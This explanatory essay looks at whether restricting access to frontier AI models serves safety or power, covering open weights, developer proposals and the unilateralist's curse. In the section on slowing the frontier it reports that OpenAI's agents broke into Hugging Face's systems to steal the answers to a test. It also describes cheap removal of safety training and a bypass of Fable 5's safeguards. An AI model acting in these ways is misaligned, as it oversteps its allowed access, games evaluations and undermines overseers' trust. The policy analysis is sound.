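# Restricted Access to Frontier AI Models: Safety Policy or an Argument for Power?

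## What does it mean to restrict access to an AI model?

Restricted access to an AI model is any arrangement that limits who may use the model or hold a copy of it, whether the developer or the law imposes the limit. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their developers often argue that these models are too dangerous to make available to everyone, and critics respond that this argument serves the developers' own interests.

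AI developers were restricting access to their models before the current dispute. In 2019 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and used the time to study possible harms with outside partners. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found that developers closed or limited their language models more often after that release. By October 2026 the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, though open models were only a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article.

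### Weights, and what a copy of them allows

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights. The download is 1.51 terabytes (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). People can use a model either by running their own copy of the file or by sending requests to someone who has one.

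An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model through a website, an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). The developer or a licensed partner, such as a cloud company, runs these services.

A person who has downloaded a model can run it without the developer seeing the questions or answers. This privacy appeals to both firms with confidential data and criminals. Hardware limits which models people can run this way. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device. Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on consumer hardware, without the monitoring that a cloud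 service makes possible.

The same person can retrain the model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a modest amount of new data, can teach a model a trade or a minority language. It can also remove the model's safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts. Only the refusal training is in the weights, and it is weak. Filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's servers, so they are not included in a download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing.

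Downloaded copies of a model's weights are also permanent. On 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the American company to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Four days later Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.2 online, and no government order could have deleted them from the computers of people who then downloaded them.

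### From internal use to open source

A developer can keep a model entirely in-house, let anyone copy it, or choose something in between. Solaiman sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, API access, downloadable, and fully open. The table below adapts these levels to the current dispute, with separate rows for trusted access and hosted retraining. Trusted access means release only to users whom the developer or a government has vetted. In hosted retraining, customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's servers.

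| Step | Who can use it | What outsiders can inspect | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | What the developer chooses to publish | The developer | The developer |
| Trusted access | Vetted users | Outputs, plus anything the developer agrees to show | The developer | The developer, for one user or for all |
| Public service | Anyone who accepts the terms | Outputs | The developer | The developer |
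| Hosted retraining | Customers of the retraining service | Outputs, before and after retraining | Customers, within limits the developer sets | The developer, including the retrained versions |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | The weights, often without the training data or code | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody, once copies exist |
| Full open source | Anyone with the hardware | Weights, code, training data and documentation | Anyone, who may also rebuild it from the start | Nobody, once copies exist |

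At every step where the developer can withdraw the model, a government with authority over the developer can force it to.

Solaiman treats vetting as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. Vetting is harder to enforce with downloads, because a developer that sends weights only to selected researchers can't see whether they pass the file on. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman still considers vetting a useful barrier, but notes that it leaves critical decisions with the organisation that does the vetting.

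Restrictions also differ in how long they last. Z.ai normally publishes its weights, but in August 2026 it announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the standing practice of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such exploits.

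One model can also be offered at two levels of access at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A small group of vetted partners gets Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Whether a model is restricted therefore often has no single answer, and it is better to ask which functions are open to whom.

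Hosted retraining blurs the line between closed and open models. Gomes cites Qi and colleagues, who broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own retraining service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents. *MAIAM* acknowledges that closed models share this problem but says that removing safety training is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. These figures make the claim about cost look doubtful, although the two experiments used different models and aren't strictly comparable. The claim about irreversibility is stronger, because a developer that discovers a harmful retrained version on its own servers can delete it.

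People often say "open source" when they mean open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose essential components, such as weights, code, training data and documentation, are public under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them, though it notes that experts disagree about which components must be included. Most of the models in the present dispute are open-weight only, so outsiders can examine them and still not know what data they were trained on.

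Closed models also leak a little. Solaiman mentions that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models from the API alone. A more consequential leak is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The "student" gains some of the "teacher's" ability, and its developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights, so developers who keep their weights private still worry about who their customers are.

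### Three different acts

The word "restriction" covers three acts that differ in who decides and who has to obey.

A developer may hold back its own model. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and Z.ai did it for two weeks with GLM-5.3. The decision doesn't bind anyone else, so a rival is free to release a similar model the next day.

A developer may ask for a law that binds its competitors as well as itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. He also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A testing requirement differs from a ban, but a test that no open-weight model could pass would have the same effect, so the rule's impact would depend on its details.

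A government may also order a company to cut off access to a model. The June directive is the clearest case so far. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a given export. The department had used this power fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the directive was new because it applied laws about the transfer of sensitive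 technology to the mere use of a model.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, and that the department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

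Some cases fall between voluntary and compelled restriction. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company did not think this process was the best one. Formally, OpenAI restricted its own model, but the decision is hard to call wholly voluntary because a competitor had just had its products switched off.

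Distinguishing these acts prevents some bad inferences. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos 5, asked for a law on testing, and objected to the June order, while maintaining that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. These positions are consistent. However, a company's restraint with its own product is not evidence that the rule it proposes for everyone else is good.

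### The parties, and two readings of the developers' position

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to closed frontier models and still depend on that business (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). Most of the capable open-weight models come from the Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. In the United States, open weights have the support of the chip maker Nvidia, Meta, and Hugging Face, which hosts models for download and where Solaiman worked. The government bodies involved include the US Commerce Department, with its testing centre CAISI, and the UK's AI Security Institute. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former adviser to the Trump administration, is a prominent critic of the closed developers. A company's business model doesn't always predict its position. OpenAI and Google signed an industry letter defending open weights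 in July 2026, but Anthropic did not (Constantin, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

On the safety reading, developers who argue for restriction are responding to a real danger in the only way the technology permits. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. No safeguard holds perfectly, but a developer that hosts its model can notice a bypass and repair it. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Nobody can send such a repair to copies already downloaded. Releasing a model too early is therefore harder to correct than holding it back too long, since the developer can always release it later but cannot recall downloaded copies. Amodei adds that attack may be much faster than defence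 in biology, with a capable model helping someone weaponise a virus quickly while countermeasures take years. If all this is right, a responsible developer would hold back its strongest models even if this lost it money, and would want its rivals to have the same duty.

Those who see restricted access as an argument for power point to the benefits for closed developers. These companies sell what open-weight developers give away, so any rule that makes it harder to publish weights protects their revenue. Sacks and others call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry deliberately bends the rules away from the public interest and towards its own. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models, but doesn't accuse them of regulatory capture. Masnick (2026) is blunter in *Anthropic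 Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, whose headline goes on to say that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good."

Control over access to a general-purpose technology brings power as well as money, which would be worrying even if everyone in charge were sincere. Whoever holds that control decides who may use the technology, for what, and on what terms, and can withdraw access at short notice. Solaiman warns that a few rich companies also gain influence over how models behave and the direction of the field. Gomes points to countries that can't train a frontier model themselves, for which downloadable weights are one of the few alternatives to depending on a foreign provider. The evidence that the models are dangerous comes largely from the companies that hold them, and outsiders can't fully check it without the access those companies control.

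Both readings can be true at once, because the safety reading is mainly a claim about what models can do and whether a release can be undone, while the power reading is mainly about who profits and who decides. A company may profit from restricting a model that really is dangerous. It may also sincerely fear a model but choose the wrong remedy, or choose the right one for selfish reasons. Amodei concedes that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, and adds that this "has never been my goal". He is an interested party, so his account of his motives can't settle the matter. Supporters of open release have interests too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot can give its weights away and still sell access through its API, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models.

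## What have the leading AI developers asked for?

When OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, they promised to encourage researchers to publish and said that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world". OpenAI narrowed this promise in its Charter of April 2018, writing that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". A year later it held back the full GPT-2. The Charter also committed OpenAI, but no other developer, to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first.

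By 2023 OpenAI was asking for rules that would bind its rivals as well as itself. On 16 May Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability and revoke licences when necessary. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. A few days later he and two co-founders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that companies and open-source projects should remain free to build models below a significant capability threshold.

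Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, developed the idea that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*, with co-authors who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that abilities spread quickly through open release or theft. They wanted official safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some means of enforcement. One option was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly to train one. The paper set out most of what the companies would ask for three years later, though it wasn't a statement of any company's policy.

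### From transparency to a power to block

In between, the companies asked for less. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risks that the governor then vetoed. OpenAI opposed it and said such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic sought amendments, then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that 16 companies had already promised to follow. The developers would have had to publish their plans but could still have decided what to put in them.

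Amodei later explained this caution in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. The company therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. These laws apply to Anthropic as well as its large competitors.

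His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, still belonged to this cautious phase. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. According to an analysis on Lawfare, Amodei repeatedly insisted that regulation should spare smaller companies that aren't working at the frontier. He also wanted an honest search for evidence of danger, one that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

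In June Amodei wrote that transparency alone was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. He compared frontier models to airliners, which the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates, and argued that government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

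Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, lists recommended provisions but does not include the text of a bill, although Amodei called it a legislative proposal. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that few companies are this large. Anthropic is one of them, so the proposal would apply to it as well as to its main rivals. A small company with a dangerous model would not be covered, but Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

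A covered developer would have to:

- test its models for the four risks and publish a summary of the results
- publish a risk report at least every six months
- report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days
- give an independent evaluator its unredacted reports and access to its most capable models
- protect its model weights and watch for distillation by outsiders.

The framework is softer than the essay on blocking releases. Anthropic firmly recommends fines for skipped evaluations and a ban on false statements, but lists the power to stop a release under "possible approaches". An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court for each of these remedies, or let it act only on listed violations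 and never on its own view of the risk. Developers would not need an evaluator's approval before a release. The evaluator would review the developer's periodic risk report, and the developer would publish its test results when it released the model. The proposal therefore falls short of the essay's comparison with airliners, which may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified them, and even further short of the licence that Altman described in 2023.

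The framework has no clause on open weights, and some of its provisions don't suit them. An agency can't restrict access to files that people have already downloaded, and Anthropic doesn't explain how a duty to protect weights would apply to a developer that plans to publish them.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank that annotated OpenAI's proposal, found that it differed sharply from Anthropic's because its outside evaluator could not block a release. The institute also observed that most of what OpenAI's regime needed in order to work did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. In June, therefore, Anthropic was asking for more government power over both companies than OpenAI was.

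### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Neither proposal included much about the open-weight models that were catching up. The dispute over those models began in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 and reports appeared that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia hosted a copy and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, but Microsoft had coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The first signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first, and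 The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* called them the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

The signatories ask government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, widen access to computing for startups and researchers, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". These requests don't commit the signatories to anything. Their economic argument is that open weights let a hospital or a small firm use an advanced model without training one, paying frontier prices, or depending on a single supplier.

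Their safety case is more contentious. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as good as the attackers', that many outside researchers will find flaws that a single company misses, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is hard to reconcile with the closed developers' earlier requests for testing for harms that haven't happened yet. The letter also doesn't mention China, although the reported ban concerned Chinese models and the signatories defend open weights as a foundation of American leadership.

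Anthropic replied on 27 July with a statement in Amodei's own voice. In its best-known line, he denies that Anthropic ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. The June framework is consistent with that, but Amodei goes further in the reply, calling open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He says that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither of the dangers he worries about. The greater danger is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, builds stronger models than the United States and uses them for military superiority or repression. It could train such a model in secret and never publish the weights. His second worry is that terrorists or criminals misuse a powerful model, or that the model itself behaves dangerously. He thinks open weights may well make this worse, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely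 to be the ones misusing the models, so banning their use of them would do little.

In place of a ban, Amodei makes three requests, and they don't fall on the same people.

He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that more computing produces more capable models and that China can make only a limited number of chips. These measures would bind chip sellers such as Nvidia and restrain Chinese developers, but they would place no requirements on Anthropic, which sells models.

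Amodei wants action against industrial-scale distillation. Distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch, so Chinese developers can get more out of the chips they have. He says it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. A rule against it would formally bind Anthropic too, but would mainly protect companies with models worth copying.

Of Amodei's three requests, only mandatory safety tests before release, for open and closed models alike, would put a substantial new duty on Anthropic. Models below a capability threshold would be exempt, including those from startups and universities. Amodei says testing should settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can make them safer. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts as one promising method. The testing would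 work only if it were global and China took part. He thinks Chinese participation is possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Without China's agreement, an American testing law could stop American open-weight releases and leave the Chinese ones online.

The two documents agree on several points. Amodei accepts the signatories' view that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, "at least for some use cases", strengthen competition. Both sides want targeted measures against improper distillation, though the signatories take more care to protect ordinary distillation, which they describe as a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models. They disagree mainly about safety. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop, and that broad access helps attackers more than defenders. He doesn't claim to have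 shown this, and says tests should decide. The signatories argue from the record of open-source software, which is suggestive but doesn't show that the same holds for biology.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI signed the letter but also wants mandatory testing, so it doesn't belong fully to either side. It has published open-weight models, most notably the two gpt-oss models of August 2025. In their documentation, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that it would then have no way to revoke access. Before the release, it retrained the larger model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. In effect, OpenAI judges open releases case by case and accepts them if the model is too weak to be very dangerous even when misused, a condition that gets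 harder to meet as models improve.

OpenAI has said much the same about distillation as Anthropic. In February 2026 it told the House of Representatives' select committee on China that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using the technique to free-ride on American developers' work. OpenAI could sign the open letter without giving up this complaint, because the letter allows action against unlawful extraction.

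OpenAI's requests for regulation grew firmer over the summer. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, a top OpenAI executive endorsed the Frontier Act, which would make AI companies submit to outside safety reviews. Under the 22 July text published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), licensed reviewers would assess whether a "very large frontier developer" manages catastrophic risk adequately. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, and Anthropic recommends that federal law follow SB 53's definition, so the two companies mean the same thing by catastrophic risk.

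In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". A gate that a model can fail would go considerably further than the June proposal, whose evaluator could only give an opinion. The rules would apply to every developer of sufficiently capable models, open or closed, including OpenAI. They would partly contradict the July letter if its "premature restrictions" include a test that would be harder for open-weight models to pass, but not if the letter is only about bans.

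### Slowing the frontier

While the companies argued over who should have the models, many of their employees worried more about how fast the models were improving. More than a thousand of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, and Willison counted 1,324 signatures by early August. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human understanding and control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

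The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both officially backed the statement. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers asked for the means of slowing down to be prepared, not for a slowdown now. Signing therefore required little of a company. Any resulting mechanism would bind every frontier developer, since the purpose is that no company should have to slow down first.

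The subject became more urgent after OpenAI's AI agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Limits on customer access would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's internal testing.

Amodei drew on it in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had come to believe that developers should slow down because AI was speeding up its own improvement, and because a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.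 Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. Amodei wrote that the companies would need government support to reach an agreement because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and that "pacing is not stopping". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepted that the race for market share was likely to lead to bad outcomes, but objected that Amodei was proposing to pace a race his own company was winning, and that the industry shouldn't police itself.

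Amodei partly answered that objection on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the most recent detailed statement by the head of a leading developer. He wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). His outline for a federal law goes well beyond what Anthropic proposed in June.

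| | Anthropic's June framework | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|
| When developers assess risk | At least every six months, with test results at major releases | Whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using it internally |
| Who checks | An independent evaluator, with a government body as a possible later substitute | Government agencies or organisations they license, plus evaluators embedded in each company |
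| What government could stop | Further releases and, in extreme cases, use of a released model | Commercial releases, and also training and internal use |
| Limits on speed | None | A waiting period before a much stronger model may help improve later ones, and rules on the industry's overall pace |
| State laws | Congress may override them only narrowly, and only with an equally strong federal law | States free to go further in most areas |

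The government's power over a developer's internal use of its models is the largest change. Most arguments about restricted access concern what outsiders may do with a model, and a developer can address nearly all of them by keeping its best model to itself. Under the November outline, the government could also take the model away from the developer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent such decisions from being arbitrary or secret.

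The proposed duties would fall on every frontier company in the United States, and Anthropic has begun to apply some of them to itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. The law Amodei has in mind would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic is asking for a wait several times longer than the one it has adopted. This makes sense if it fears falling behind competitors that don't wait, but it leaves most of the restraint dependent on a law that doesn't exist.

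Amodei still wants to restrict what China can obtain. He calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to Chinese use of foreign data centres over the internet, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security as the three bills Amodei supports for this purpose. Amodei argues that these controls would let American companies slow down without losing their lead.

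## Why might it be safer if few organisations controlled the strongest models?

Most of the closed developers' requests rest on the steward argument, which is the claim that the world is safer if a few responsible organisations control the strongest models. Its supporters rarely set it out in full, but it needs six premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.
2. A developer that keeps its weights can monitor users and ban those who misuse the model.
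3. In some fields, a powerful model helps attackers more than defenders.
4. The more developers are able to release a dangerous model, the likelier it is that one of them will.
5. A few leading developers can slow down together more easily than many can.
6. The organisations in control will be competent, secure and well-meaning.

Only the last premise concerns who the controllers are, and without it the other five would be reasons to worry about them.

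### What a closed developer can take back

Neither side disputes that weights can't be recalled once downloaded, so delay seems the safer mistake, but delay can also do harm that ending it doesn't undo. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that because almost 1% of the people alive die each year, even a modest delay would matter a lot to the present generation if very advanced AI could greatly reduce the death rate. The permanence of a release is a reason for extra care with models that may be dangerous, but not for withholding models in general.

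Theft of a closed model's weights is also permanent. A thief who copies them can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can, so a developer can reliably withdraw a closed model only as long as its security holds.

Monitoring and bans work only on the developer's own customers. Someone Anthropic bans can try another company, or download an open-weight model that is a few months behind. A ban therefore mostly delays misuse, which is valuable if defenders can use the extra time. A software company can fix many flaws in three months, but a vaccine maker can do much less.

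### Attack and defence in biology

Amodei's main example of a field that favours attackers is biology. In Anthropic's July statement, he supposes that an attacker with a capable model could attack using only widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. His best case is Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines. The comparison is fair for protecting a whole population, but less so for designing a vaccine. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but producing the doses and vaccinating people took much longer. AI can probably speed up design more than production or vaccination.

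Bostrom had described the same danger in general terms. He expects that if a destructive microorganism becomes cheap to engineer but remains very expensive to protect against, someone in a world with many independent actors would eventually release it. They might do so by accident, for blackmail, in a war or out of a wish to destroy. The chance of avoiding this falls as more actors gain access to the technology.

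The opposing view, that wide access helps defenders more, is a good argument about software but applies poorly to biology. The signatories of the July open letter hold this view, and Bostrom quotes an early version from Elon Musk, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". A programmer who fixes a software flaw can copy the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost, and the people who need to find flaws include small firms and volunteers whom a vetting scheme would be slow to reach. In biology, each dose of a drug or vaccine has to be made and delivered. The defenders are also fewer and easier to identify, since most work in laboratories, drug companies and health agencies. A trusted-access scheme could serve many of them without giving the same model to everyone.

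Amodei's example assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an attacker mainly lacks knowledge. If attackers more often lack laboratory skill or materials, a model that explains the science adds less to the danger, and governments can also control the materials. Defence could also become faster. In his June essay, Amodei writes that new drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the approval process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail, and that reform may help with biodefence. He still thinks that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than hacking. Neither he nor the signatories offer a measurement, and how much today's open-weight models add to the danger is a separate, empirical question. If he is right about biology, the natural remedy is to restrict a model's biological abilities, which may not require restricting the whole model.

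### One careless developer is enough

Suppose several developers can each build the same dangerous model, and each wants to release it only if doing so would benefit the world. Each tests the model and decides independently. Even if most judge correctly and hold it back, one mistaken developer is enough to put the weights online. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". Many people could have done this before him, but it took only one to introduce what became the country's most reviled pest.

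If each of *n* developers has a chance *p* of mistaking a dangerous release for a safe one, and they err independently, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>, or 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup> with a 10% error rate. The error rates in the table are illustrative.

| Developers able to release the model | Chance of a dangerous release if each errs 10% of the time | Chance if each errs 1% of the time |
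|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

In this model, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone whether to release, and in a larger group the most optimistic member is likely to be further from the truth. This problem arises even though no developer is greedy, reckless or generally biased towards release.

The table also shows that the risk can be reduced without limiting the number of developers. Fifty developers who each err 1% of the time are about as safe as five who each err 10% of the time, so a testing standard that cut every developer's error rate to a tenth would achieve about as much as a rule that removed nine in ten developers.

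In the fuller version of the model, each developer's estimate is the true value of the release plus a random error, so the error rate depends on how harmful the release would be. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each developer has a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial, and the chance that at least one of four developers will think so is about 50%. If the harm is three times as large as a typical error, the chance per developer falls to about 0.1%, and even with fifty developers the overall risk is only 6% or 7%. The curse is therefore worst for releases that are moderately harmful or hard to assess, and AI models may well be hard to assess. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on a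 company's tests may only mean that the system learned to game them in training.

If all developers rely on the same flawed test, their errors are no longer independent. In the extreme case, they are all right or all wrong together, and the risk is 10% whether there is one developer or fifty. If there is an even chance that five developers share one judgement or judge independently, the risk is about 25%, compared with 41% for full independence. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for having few developers. They also make agreement among developers less reassuring, because fifty companies that have all run the same flawed test have little more evidence than one company would.

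The curse can also prevent useful releases. If any of five parties can block a beneficial release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues compare such cases to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. AI developers have no veto over one another, so an overcautious company usually just loses customers to a bolder one. A single controller would have no rival to correct any excessive caution. A system in which a company, an evaluator and an agency all had to approve each release would give each of them a veto, much like the permanent members of the Security Council.

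Restricting developers in one country reduces the number of decision-makers there but not elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues foresaw this problem, noting that if everyone defers to national law, the country that views an initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

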